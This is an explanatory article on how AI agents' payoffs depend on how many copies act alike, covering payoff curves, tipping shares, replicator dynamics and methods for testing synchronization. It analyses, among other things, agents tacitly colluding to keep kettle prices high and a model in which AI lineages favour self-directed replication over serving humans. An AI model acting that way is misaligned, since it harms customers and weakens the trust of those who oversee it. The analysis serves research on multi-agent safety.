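# When a behaviour pays only because many AI agents adopt it: how to test for it, detect it and govern it

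## Payoffs that depend on how many others do the same

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a user, for example by booking, buying, setting prices, trading or sending jobs to a server. Its results often depend on what other people's agents are doing at the same time. A payoff is frequency-dependent if it changes with the share of the population doing the same thing. Some behaviours benefit an agent until too many others adopt them. Others lose money for an agent that tries them alone and benefit it only when enough others join in. Biologists and economists have studied both patterns for decades. They now matter in practice for AI because so many agents are copies, meaning they run the same or nearly the same model for different users.

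Crowding is the easier pattern to see. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a single round to complete it. One server could take six jobs and the other two, so the agents could have completed eight in total. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent picked the larger server. When all nine did, six jobs succeeded, three failed and the smaller server went unused. Each agent then had a 6/9 chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to the smaller server. Telling the agents how many rivals remained did not prevent the crowding, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every request to the larger server.

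Prices can work the other way round, so that a high price pays off only if the other sellers charge it too. Suppose a dozen online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $20, and each lets an agent set its price. If all twelve charge $25, they share the customers and earn $5 per kettle. A shop that raises its price to $30 alone loses its customers. If all twelve charge $30, they earn $10 per kettle, and a shop that then drops back to $25 gains little, provided that the other agents match the cut within minutes.

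### Payoff curves and tipping shares

The adoption share, x, is the fraction of agents in a setting that follow a given behaviour. The payoff curve plots the behaviour's advantage over its alternative against x. For simplicity, we assume the alternative has a payoff of zero at every share, so the curve directly gives an adopter's gain or loss.

If each adopter gains 3 − 5x, where x is the share of agents that have adopted the behaviour, a lone adopter gains almost 3. The gain falls to 2 at x = 0.2, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 0.6. At x = 0.8, each adopter loses 1. Agents therefore have a reason to join below 0.6 and to leave above it, so the population settles at x = 0.6.

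That resting point is poor for the group. The total gain per head of population is x(3 − 5x), which peaks at 0.45 when the share is 0.3 and falls to zero at 0.6. Agents keep adopting the behaviour until they have used up the whole gain.

Some experiments with AI agents also use payoffs that change linearly with the share of participants making the same choice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) uses a game with two identical roads, where the travel time on each road is 20 plus 80 times the share of commuters on it. If x is the share on one road, that road's travel-time advantage over the other is 80 − 160x, which is zero at an even split. Average travel time is 60 at an even split and 100 when everyone takes the same road.

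If the payoff to each adopter is 5x − 2, where x is the adoption share, a lone adopter loses 2, adopters break even at a share of 0.4, and each gains 3 at full adoption. Here 0.4 is the tipping share, the adoption share above which a behaviour that loses money for a few adopters becomes profitable. A population that starts below it drifts back to zero adoption, even though everyone would be better off by 3 if they all adopted together.

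The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a choice whose payoff depends on how many others make it. *Newsweek* had reported in 1969 that ice hockey players would not adopt helmets on their own, because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage and some feared ridicule. The magazine expected helmets to spread only if a bad injury frightened players or a rule required them. A rule works because all players start wearing helmets together, so nobody is at a disadvantage from wearing one while most others do not.

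### Where the idea comes from

Biologists studied such payoffs before game theorists did. Svensson and Connallon (2019), in *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, credit Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright with the first descriptions of frequency-dependent selection. Fisher argued that most species have about as many males as females because parents who produce the rarer sex have an advantage, which shrinks as more parents do the same. In 1958, Richard Lewontin contributed a general method for testing whether a population near its balance point returns to it. Research on choices that become less rewarding as more people or firms make them developed separately. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) traces it from Robert Rosenthal's congestion games of 1973 to the El Farol bar problem, in which a night out is worthwhile only if the bar is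 not too crowded.

Game theory entered biology with Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. They wanted to know why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. They programmed five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing, and averaged the payoffs, with 60 points for a win and minus 100 for a serious injury. They then looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which are roughly those that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population follows them.

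"Hawk", which always attacks, fails that test. Among "Mice", which retreat at the first dangerous blow, a Hawk averages 80 points and a Mouse 29. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages minus 19.5 and a Mouse 19.5. In a population of Hawks and Mice, Hawk's payoff curve is therefore 51 − 90x, so Hawk loses its advantage once its share reaches about 0.57. The curve is close to a scaled-up version of the 3 − 5x example.

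The same payoff table also contains a tipping share. When Hawks are mixed with "Retaliators", which fight conventionally unless attacked, Hawk's curve is 49.9x − 47.1. Hawk does worse than Retaliator, mostly by a wide margin, until it makes up about 94 per cent of the population, and slightly better beyond that. Yet a Hawk among Hawks averages minus 19.5, while a Retaliator among Retaliators averages 29. Passing a tipping share can therefore leave a population worse off. The curve shows only whether adopting beats abstaining, given what everyone else is doing, and the payoffs from both may have fallen.

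A behaviour's payoff can also depend on how common a different behaviour is. Maynard Smith and Price describe a fourth strategy that fights conventionally but occasionally tests its opponent with a dangerous move. They found that it replaces Retaliator once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, because only Mice back down when tested.

### How the share moves

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, turned this static test into an equation of motion, now known as the replicator equation. If x_i is the share of behaviour i, f_i its payoff, and f̄ the average payoff across the population, then

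dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

In words, a behaviour's share grows in proportion to its present size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The mechanism can be offspring who inherit a strategy, or individuals who switch to whatever is doing well. With two behaviours, f_i − f̄ works out as (1 − x) times the difference between the two payoffs. That difference is the payoff curve, written a(x), so the equation becomes

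dx/dt = x(1 − x) a(x).

The share of adopters stops changing when nobody adopts, when everybody does, or where a(x) crosses zero. The sign of a(x) after a small change in the share shows which of these points are stable. A crossing is stable if a(x) slopes down through zero, because a small excess of adopters makes adoption a losing choice and the share falls back. If a(x) slopes up, the crossing is unstable, because a small excess makes adoption more attractive and the share keeps rising.

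| Payoff curve | Nobody adopts (x = 0) | Curve crosses zero | Everybody adopts (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − 5x | Unstable: a newcomer gains 3 | x = 0.6, stable | Unstable: a leaver avoids a loss of 2 |
| 5x − 2 | Stable: a newcomer loses 2 | x = 0.4, unstable | Stable: a leaver gives up 3 |

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) show in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that when the payoffs of two behaviours change linearly with the share of the population using each, only three outcomes are possible, unless the two payoffs are always equal. One behaviour drives out the other, the two coexist at a stable mix, or the starting mix determines which behaviour everyone ends up with. The result assumes a very large population whose members meet at random and whose mix of behaviours changes smoothly.

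The assumption most likely to fail for software is that the share of agents adopting the behaviour, x, changes smoothly. Suppose instead that it moves in steps, each equal to k times x(1 − x)(3 − 5x), where a larger k means a stronger reaction to the last round's payoffs. Lewontin's method uses the slope of that step near the balance point, here 0.6. *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment* (Chevin, Gompert and Nosil, 2021) labels this slope D, and in this example D is −1.2k. With k = 0.5, the share approaches 0.6 from one side. With k = 1.5, it overshoots at every step, but each swing is about a fifth smaller than the last. With k = 2, D is below −2 and small swings grow. In the paper's model, such swings eventually settle into a regular cycle or, if the slope is steep enough, become chaotic. A behaviour that has a balance point can therefore fail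 to stay near it because all the agents react too strongly at once.

### What selects among AI agents

Software does not reproduce as organisms do, so successful behaviours must spread in some other way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes several selection pressures. The most obvious today is training, which adjusts a model's parameters towards an objective. The report compares this to the development of a single organism. Natural selection more closely resembles the way developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy, replace or ban.

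Training that rewards an agent for beating others, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, may favour aggression, deception or spite. Training on human data can pass on human biases, including the habit of treating every negotiation as a contest that one side must lose. Agents that keep adapting to one another can also develop unintended abilities, as when agents in a game of hide and seek learned to use tools.

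Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which populations of agents played a repeated cooperation game over several generations and passed on successful strategies. Agents running Anthropic's Claude cooperated at rates of roughly 80 to 90 per cent throughout. Those running OpenAI's GPT-4 began near 70 per cent and declined, and those running Google's Gemini often stayed below 60 per cent. The models are old now and each result rests on five runs, so the ranking is of little use. The broader finding is more likely to hold up: under the same rules of inheritance, cooperation developed differently depending on which model the agents ran.

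Frequency dependence and the intensity of selection both carry over naturally from evolutionary game theory. For AI, the intensity of selection covers how fast agents take up the successful behaviours of their peers and how fast users and developers replace one agent with another. It corresponds to k above and can be very high, since a developer can rewrite an agent in an afternoon. It is less clear how much of the rest of the theory applies, and Hammond and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The replicator equation applies only if payoffs feed back into adoption. If a user never learns that an agent's job failed because of crowding, or a developer trains on something other than users' results, the share may not move in the direction the payoff curve suggests.

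### What changes when the agents are copies

The standard theory, as Taylor and Jonker develop it from Maynard Smith and Price, tests whether a population is stable when a small fraction of it switches strategy. Taylor and Jonker note that a subgroup would change the dynamics if it acted in concert, sharing its gains to hold its mix of strategies together, and that handling such cases would take "a new kind of game theory". Copies of an AI agent come close to acting in concert without any agreement, because they share a policy, or decision procedure, and changing it changes them all.

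On the earlier curve, 5x − 2, if 5 per cent of users try the behaviour, each loses 1.75 and most will give it up, so adoption one user at a time never reaches the tipping share. But if copies of a single model make up 60 per cent of the agents, and its developer ships an update that adds the behaviour to their shared policy, the share goes from 0 to 0.6 in one step. Adopters gain 1 straight away, the remaining 40 per cent have a reason to follow, and the population moves on to full adoption and a gain of 3 each. Nobody bears the early losses, because the population skips the shares at which they occur. Hofbauer and Sigmund call the share that newcomers must exceed the "invasion barrier". A strategy that is stable against a rare newcomer can still give way to one that arrives in large enough numbers.

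A single user who compares the payoffs at today's share has no reason to adopt. A developer may have one if it judges an update by the average result across all its users. It then compares zero with 5s − 2, where s is its own share of the agents, so the update is an improvement whenever s exceeds 0.4. The developer need not intend any coordination; it may simply train on outcomes from a setting where many agents already run its model.

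The same kind of step does damage on a crowded curve. Suppose every agent is a copy and the population rests at 0.6 under 3 − 5x. Copies can hold this mix only if their policy is partly random or they receive different inputs. An update that makes the model always take the option that looks best moves the share from 0.6 to 1, and everyone loses 2.

The nine agents at the two servers were in a similar position. They all read the same prompt and chose without knowing what the others were doing, so their choices were independent draws from the same probabilities. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that if each agent had picked the larger server with probability 0.74, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average. Instead, the agents picked it almost every time and completed about six jobs.

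Once every agent has adopted the behaviour, the population can get stuck there even though leaving would pay. In the replicator equation, the factor x(1 − x) is zero at full adoption, so the share of adopters doesn't change. Success spreads by imitation, and no agent is left doing the alternative for others to imitate. A mixed population always has a few dissenters whose better results can spread, but a population of copies may have to wait for random exploration or the next update. If that update switches every agent, the share falls to zero and no agent gets the gain of 3 available to a lone adopter.

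How often real deployments meet these conditions depends on how concentrated the market is. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models because frontier training costs so much, though they note that newcomers had recently produced strong models more cheaply. Their suggestions include gradual deployment of updates and, for the most important systems, rules on whether updates may happen at the same time.

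### Acting alike, gaining by it, and harming others by it

People often confuse three claims about a group of agents: that they act alike, that they gain from acting alike, and that their acting alike harms someone else. These claims have to be tested separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Agents can act alike without affecting one another's results. When Ezaki and colleagues cut the number of waiting jobs from nine to six, Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every request to the larger server. No job was lost, because the server now had room for all of them.

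Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, designed an experiment to separate baseline similarity, which exists regardless of incentives, from similarity that responds to them. Language models showed high baseline similarity. Like people, they also became more or less alike when the rewards changed. They coordinated extremely well on a common action but were worse than people at staying different when difference was rewarded. A finding that agents made the same choice is therefore weak evidence that they benefited from doing so, since many would have made the same choice anyway.

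A gain from acting alike can exist even when nobody is getting it. This is true of a population stuck at zero under 5x − 2, and it was true of the hockey players who went without helmets. When adopters do get the gain, it may not harm outsiders. A league in which everyone wears a helmet has fewer head injuries and no obvious victims. The kettle sellers, by contrast, gain at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues use the word collusion only for such cases, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, in which the rest of society wants them to compete. Helmets and kettle prices can have the same payoff curve because the curve includes only the adopters' gains and losses.

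Copies can harm others without gaining anything themselves. Suppose twenty commuters use the two roads described earlier, and ten are copies while the other ten are people split evenly between the roads. If all the copies take the same road, it carries fifteen travellers and its travel time is 80, while the other road's is 40. The five people on the busy road and all ten copies each lose 20 compared with an even split.

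## Testing whether a behaviour pays alone or only in numbers

The curves 3 − 5x and 5x − 2 are invented examples. To find the curve for a real behaviour, an experimenter has to run agents together in different mixtures and record what each one earns. A population whose agents all behave the same way gives only one end of the curve.

### The procedure in order

1. Name the behaviour and its alternative precisely enough that someone reading the logs could tell which one an agent followed. "Charges $30 for the kettle" against "charges $25" will do, but "cooperates" will not.
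2. Decide whose payoff counts before running anything. For the kettle sellers it is probably the profit of the shop that runs the agent. What customers lose belongs in a separate column, because it has no bearing on whether a shop gains by raising its price.
3. Run mixed populations at several adoption shares, including a lone adopter and a lone holdout. Assign the behaviour to agents at random and keep everything else the same.
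4. At each share, plot the difference between what an adopter earns and what the same agent would have earned with the alternative, with an interval for the uncertainty. Each run counts as one observation however many agents took part, because agents in the same run share its history and its luck.
5. Classify the curve by its sign. If it is positive everywhere, the behaviour pays alone and in numbers. If it starts positive and turns negative, the behaviour suffers from crowding. If it starts negative and turns positive, there is a tipping share. If it is negative everywhere, the behaviour never pays the adopter. Where the interval includes zero, the sign is unknown and the experimenter needs more runs.

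In practice, the benefit of a behaviour can also rise and then fall as more agents adopt it. The behaviour might be worthwhile only between 30 and 70 per cent adoption, and testing only at the lowest and highest levels would miss this.

The comparison between adopting and not adopting is easy to get wrong, because an agent that switches also changes the adoption share. If three other agents have adopted, the agent's choice is between becoming the fourth adopter and leaving the number at three. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same run shows who is ahead, which matters if agents copy whoever is ahead, but it doesn't show whether an agent would have gained by switching.

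### Payoff tables from mixed populations

Computer scientists call this approach empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe it as a loop. The analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates some of their combinations, and treats the average payoffs as the payoffs of a simplified game. The analyst then works out which combinations are stable in that game, looks for new strategies that would do better, and simulates again. Stability is measured by regret, the most that any player could gain by switching alone. Regret is zero at a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome.

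The payoffs can go into a heuristic payoff table, which Walsh and colleagues introduced in 2002 in a study of pricing and bidding with up to twenty agents and three strategies. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number following each strategy matters, so the table has one row for each possible set of numbers. Twenty agents and three strategies need 231 rows, compared with about 3.5 billion if the table tracked which agent did what.

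*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, an experiment in which language-model agents play a game about a shared disaster in groups of six. Each agent starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

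The researchers mixed every pair of five production models in every split of the six places, with ten games for each split and risk level. These are the average payoffs for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B when p is 0.9:

| Gemini agents in the group | Payoff to each Gemini agent | Payoff to each Qwen agent | Gain if one Qwen agent became a Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.15 | −0.15 |
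| 1 | 2.00 | 2.18 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.17 | +1.64 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 3.73 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.20 | +6.96 |
| 5 | 9.16 | 9.52 | +10.48 |
| 6 | 20.00 | – | – |

Each figure in the last column is the difference between earnings in two rows. For example, the one Qwen agent earns 9.52 alongside five Gemini agents. It would earn 20.00 as a sixth Gemini agent, a gain of 10.48.

Gemini agents nearly always pay 2 in every round. Qwen agents mostly do the same for nine rounds and then pay nothing in the last, so the pool stops just short of the target. It still falls short with one Gemini agent and five Qwen agents. An agent clearly benefits from being a Gemini agent only when at least four of the other five are Gemini agents too, so the curve has a tipping share.

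The swings in the middle of the column are noise. An agent that has paid 20 units expects to keep 2 if the group fails and 20 if it succeeds, so one success in ten games raises the average by 1.8. A single success with three Gemini agents accounts for both the +1.64 and the −1.73. The jump to 9.16 with five Gemini agents rests on four successes in ten games, which is weak evidence alone. But success hardly depended on p, so it makes sense to pool the three risk levels tested. Groups with four Gemini agents then succeeded in none of 30 games, and groups with five succeeded in 11 of 30.

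*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) links the number of runs to how far an analyst can trust the result. If every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, no player at an apparent equilibrium could gain more than 2ε by switching. The factor of two arises because the table may overstate the player's current payoff by ε and understate the alternative payoff by as much. In the row with five Gemini agents, where each game's payoff is about 2 or about 20, the standard error of the average is about 2.8 after ten games and would be about 0.6 after 200.

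In the same row, the Qwen agent earns 0.36 more than its neighbours but would have earned 10.48 more as a Gemini agent, so an agent can be ahead of its neighbours and still gain from switching. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy others with higher payoffs, and the outcome depended on population size. With six agents, who form a single group, Qwen was the most common model in the long run. At p = 0.9, copying in this population led to groups that reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random.

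With 30 agents mixing at random, Gemini took over completely at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. A single Qwen newcomer lowers the payoffs of only the Gemini agents it meets. The payoffs in the table imply an average of about 18.1 for the 29 Gemini agents and 9.52 for the newcomer, so few of them have a reason to copy it. At p = 0.9, a population of seven was enough to favour Gemini.

### One agent's choice and a shared policy

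An experimenter can use the payoff table for two tests. The one-agent test switches a single agent, holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, and compares that agent's payoff before and after. In a group of six Qwen agents, switching one to Gemini lowers its payoff by 0.15. The shared-policy test switches every agent that runs the policy and compares the average payoff before and after. Switching all six agents to Gemini raises the average from 2.15 to 20.00. A user choosing an agent needs the one-agent result, while a developer about to update all six needs the shared-policy result, as might an agent that reasons about what its copies will do.

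With crowding, the two tests disagree in the other direction. If each adopter gains 3 − 5x, where x is the share adopting, the one-agent test favours adopting until the share reaches 0.6, where the gain falls to zero. The shared-policy test favours stopping at 0.3, where the average gain, x(3 − 5x), peaks at 0.45. The slope of that average is 3 − 10x, which is the newcomer's own gain of 3 − 5x minus the loss of 5x that the newcomer causes existing adopters, which the one-agent test leaves out.

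Switching every copy yields −2 and switching none yields 0, so an experimenter who tried only these two extremes would miss the peak. A shared-policy test should therefore also include policies under which each copy adopts the behaviour with some intermediate probability, and try several such probabilities.

A behaviour can also fail the one-agent test at every share and still pass the shared-policy test. In a public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all players. With four players, a contributor gets back half of the unit, so contributing lowers that player's payoff by 0.5 however many others contribute. The payoff curve is therefore flat and has no tipping share. Yet everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Even when everyone contributes, each player still gains by stopping,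 whereas above a tipping share nobody does.

### When correlation makes the behaviour worthwhile

Two groups of agents with the same average adoption rate can differ greatly in how often enough of them act at once. Suppose 100 agents each act with probability 0.3, and acting benefits them only if at least 50 do it. If the agents choose independently, the number acting usually falls between 21 and 39, and it reaches 50 about 2 times in 100,000. If they are perfectly correlated copies, all 100 act together 30 per cent of the time, so they benefit whenever they act.

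Suppose that acting costs 1 and that each participant receives 4 if enough others join. Each copy earns a net 3 whenever the copies act, or 0.9 per round on average. An independent agent that acts needs at least 49 of the other 99 to act too, which happens about 4 times in 100,000, so on average it loses almost exactly 1. The prize would have to be about 27,000 times the cost for acting to be worthwhile. The act and each agent's tendency to do it are the same in both cases, so the difference in earnings comes entirely from the correlation between the agents' choices.

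The copies need not be a majority. With 40 copies and 60 independent agents, each acting with probability 0.3, enough agents join 29.8 per cent of the time. When the copies all act, only ten of the others need to join them, and about 18 usually do.

A test that replaces the copies with independently randomised agents will therefore miss such a behaviour, as will a report that gives only the average share. The test has to keep whatever leads the copies to act together, such as a common prompt or data feed, and log how many act in each round.

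Under crowding, where a behaviour pays less as more agents adopt it, correlated adoption lowers the average payoff. With a payoff of 3 − 5x, copies that adopt independently with probability 0.3 gain 0.45 on average. If they all adopt together 30 per cent of the time, each loses 2 when they adopt, an average loss of 0.6.

Acting together can also remove a form of insurance. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model lineages of AI instances that share a policy and pass it on to their successors. Each instance either puts all its resources into replication (the self-directed action) or uses some of them for a service to humans (the aligned action). Occasionally, a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits the whole lineage, and humans are then more willing to restore the instances that helped them.

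In one of their examples, each generation has a 5 per cent chance of a failure, helping reduces an instance's yield by 10 per cent, and humans restore only the helpers. A self-directed instance leaves 2 successors in a normal generation and none after a failure. An aligned instance, which helps, leaves 1.8 in a normal generation and 1 after a failure. The self-directed action has the higher average, 1.90 against 1.76, but a lineage whose instances all take it dies out at the first failure. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has half its instances take each action, so it multiplies by 1.9 in a normal generation and halves in a failure.

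A lineage can use that mix only if its instances can act differently from one another. If they all follow a single coin toss in each generation, the lineage dies out the first time a failure coincides with the self-directed choice. A lineage whose instances must all act alike does best by helping every time, but after 100 generations it is typically about a fifth the size of the mixed lineage.

Coordinated action makes the outcome all or nothing and makes helping harder to sustain once lineages can restore some instances without humans. With the same numbers, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that a mixed lineage keeps some aligned instances until its own restoration capacity reaches about 53 per cent of the human capacity, whereas a coordinated lineage stops helping at about 16 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration and have no record of such failures from which to estimate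 their frequency. Even so, a table of average payoffs would have favoured the self-directed action, so a test should also record the worst outcomes that the agents share.

### Hundreds of agents and simulated users

Running hundreds of language models through repeated games is expensive, so *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models write each strategy only once. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described each strategy in plain English and then turned it into code. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as altruistic or prosocial, and half for a "Selfish" one.

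This produced 9,216 programs for three games: the public goods game, a disaster game in which half the group must contribute, and a game in which players can exhaust a shared resource. The researchers ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs written by the same model, varied the share of Collective programs, and drew 200 groups for each mix.

The curves plot the whole group's welfare against the Collective share, so they are more relevant to the shared-policy test than to the one-agent test. In the public goods game, welfare for the Claude and GPT programs collapsed at a Collective share of around 40 per cent. Their Collective programs generally seem to contribute only while a sizeable minority of the others do. Gemini's programs did well even when all of them were Selfish. With the shared resource, however, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four but not in larger groups. In groups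 of 64, even an all-Collective population achieved only half of the possible welfare.

To see which choices would spread, the researchers simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude and were more likely to copy users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations in groups of four, the population achieved 65 per cent of the possible welfare in the public goods game, 57 per cent in the disaster game and 91 per cent with the shared resource. In groups of 64, it achieved 4, 23 and 15 per cent respectively, and 81 to 91 per cent of users had Selfish agents.

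Willis and colleagues think that small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of Collective agents, whose high payoffs attract imitators. If 40 per cent of users choose Collective agents, the chance that a Collective agent's group contains only other Collective agents is about 6 per cent in a group of four and practically zero in a group of 64.

The contrast between small and large groups persisted when the researchers changed how readily users copied one another and how many games they played per generation. But it depends on the simulation's assumption that users see each other's payoffs and switch freely, with no brand loyalty or switching costs. The study is therefore better evidence about the direction in which imitation pushes large groups than about how fast or how far real users would go.

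### How the test goes wrong

Multi-agent benchmarks often test a model only against its own copies, which can make a fixed habit look like good judgement. Gemini agents playing among themselves reached the target in every game that Huynh and colleagues ran with their basic prompt. Their payments of 20 units each were sensible at p = 0.9, but they paid the same amount at p = 0.1, where paying nothing would have left each of them with an expected 36 units instead of 20. They and three of the other four models paid even at p = 0, where there was no disaster to prevent. With one Qwen agent in the group, Gemini agents succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, compared with 60 of 60 without it.

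To test adaptation directly, the researchers put each model in a group with five scripted partners. Some scripts always paid 0, 2 or 4, and others followed the group average. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimum was the equal share that most models paid by default. Nobody had told the models about the scripts, so early payments may have been a reasonable way to learn about the partners. But learning about the partners does not explain why Qwen and Grok 4.20 each paid, on average, more than 11 further units per game after the target had become unreachable.

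Testing requires running the models as well as asking them which choice earns more, because they can answer correctly and still not act on it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer at both low and high risk, but paid almost the same amount in each case.

A small population also prevents an experiment from detecting a low tipping share. In a group of six, a lone adopter is already 17 per cent of the population, so a tipping share of 5 per cent would be missed. Repeating the test at two or more sizes is an easy check, and it is worth doing because results can change with group size, as they did when Gemini's shared-resource strategies collapsed between groups of 4 and 64.

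Prompts can reveal which game the agents are playing and suggest how to play it. Both studies named the game, and Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt also hinted twice at an equal split. When they deleted the hints, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its groups began to reach the target. The tipping share in the Gemini and Qwen table might well disappear under the prompt without hints.

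Stating the goal also affected payments. At zero risk, neutral wording lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment from 20.9 to 18.0 units, but adding that only the player's own cash counted lowered it to 0.3. A tester should first describe the task as a deployed agent would encounter it, then vary the wording.

The prompt that Willis and colleagues used has another drawback for studying copies, because it described the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms or prior coordination. A model that believes this has no reason to expect its copies to choose as it does.

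The classification can depend on the payoffs the experimenter assumed. If each adopter gains bx − c when a share x of agents adopt, the tipping share is c/b. It is 0.4 for 5x − 2, rises to 0.6 if the true cost is 3, and passes 1 if the cost exceeds 5, in which case the behaviour never pays. Attitudes to risk matter too. A very cautious user might willingly give up 20 units for safety at p = 0.1, which Huynh and colleagues count as a loss. Testers can recalculate the curve from the same logs under a range of plausible payoffs and report where the classification changes, as long as they also check that the agents would have behaved the same way under those payoffs. Field trials that vary the adoption share among live agents reduce the reliance on assumed payoffs.

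A payoff table also covers only the strategies its builders included, and Wellman and colleagues list this limit among the ways an empirical game differs from the real one. Leaving out a candidate can change the results. When Huynh and colleagues removed Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna became the most common model in the population of six at every risk level they checked.

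## Measuring how alike the agents act, and why

How much copies of an agent gain or lose by acting together depends on how strongly their actions are correlated, and the right remedy depends on why they are correlated. Changing a shared data feed will make agents that react to it act less alike, but it will do little about agents that imitate one another.

### Four causes of synchronization

Agents can act alike because they run the same model, read the same inputs, imitate one another, or benefit from matching each other. Several of these causes usually operate at once, so an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed.

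| Cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Replace copies with a different model and keep the prompts | Agreement falls |
| Shared inputs | Give agents separate inputs, or describe the same situation differently | Agreement changes although the model is the same |
| Imitation | Hide what the other agents did | Agreement within each run falls, and separate runs end more alike |
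| Incentive to match | Reward matching, then differing, then neither | Agreement follows the reward |

Ballestero and colleagues varied both the model and the payoff. They asked 16 language models to name something from each of 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a month, and put each question to each model 50 times. With no reward for matching or differing, two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, two different models did so 36 per cent of the time, and two people 14 per cent. Pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy of itself therefore reduced agreement by more than a third, but different models still agreed far more often than people did.

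Agreement between copies rose to 72 per cent when matching earned a reward and fell to 27 per cent when differing did. For people, the figures were 31 and 4 per cent. The prompts with rewards also told the models to think thoroughly, which may account for some of the change. With that instruction added to the unrewarded question, copies agreed 45 per cent of the time. The reward for matching therefore probably had a larger effect than the main figures indicate, and the reward for differing had a smaller one.

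The copies had many valid answers to choose from. When the researchers had each model list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two runs of the same model agreed only 12 per cent of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about 2 percentage points. The rewards had no visible effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose copies agreed 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three conditions.

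*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested the effect of inputs by changing only the text that the agents read, while keeping the model and starting positions fixed. Seventeen agents stood on a circle. In each of 100 steps, every agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told them to gather. Groups running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini gathered in all 12 runs when the text was a short numerical summary, and in none when it was a histogram. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger of two step sizes, the agents gathered in every run with histograms and in none with the summary.

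The summary leaves out detail that the histogram keeps, so this contrast changes both the information and the wording. But GPT-5.4 Mini also responded differently to two histograms that differed only in their labels when the researchers showed it identical frozen positions. A developer who has tested for synchronization under one prompt format therefore can't assume the result holds under another. All the agents in a run read the same format, so the experiment does not show how much agreement would fall if each had its own source of information. Testing that would require giving the agents separate feeds with separate errors.

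In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested imitation by hiding other agents' choices from some agents. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could already know them. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw none of the others' choices, eight groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations, and another eight groups of 720 saw the counts with the titles sorted by popularity.

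When the counts were hidden, random halves of the group recommended the songs in nearly the same proportions. When the counts were visible, separate groups running the same model settled on different favourites. This helps to distinguish imitation from the effect of a shared model. Copies with a common taste favour the same songs in every group, whereas imitators agree within a group but differ between groups, because each group follows its own early choices. An experimenter needs more than one run to see this difference. For all 13 models, in the groups with sorted lists, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal when the counts were hidden.

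When counts were visible, the models' recommendations moved further from their independent choices than people's did in a well-known 2006 experiment. The shift was about nine times as large with unsorted lists and four times as large with sorted ones. The comparison is loose because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics.

### Why adding agents stops helping

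Suppose N agents each take an action with variance σ², and the correlation between any two actions is r. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ² [(1 − r)/N + r].

The variance can never fall below rσ², because only the first term shrinks as agents join. If the agents were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/N.

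The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number n of uncorrelated agents whose average would vary just as much. Setting σ²/n equal to the expression above gives

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

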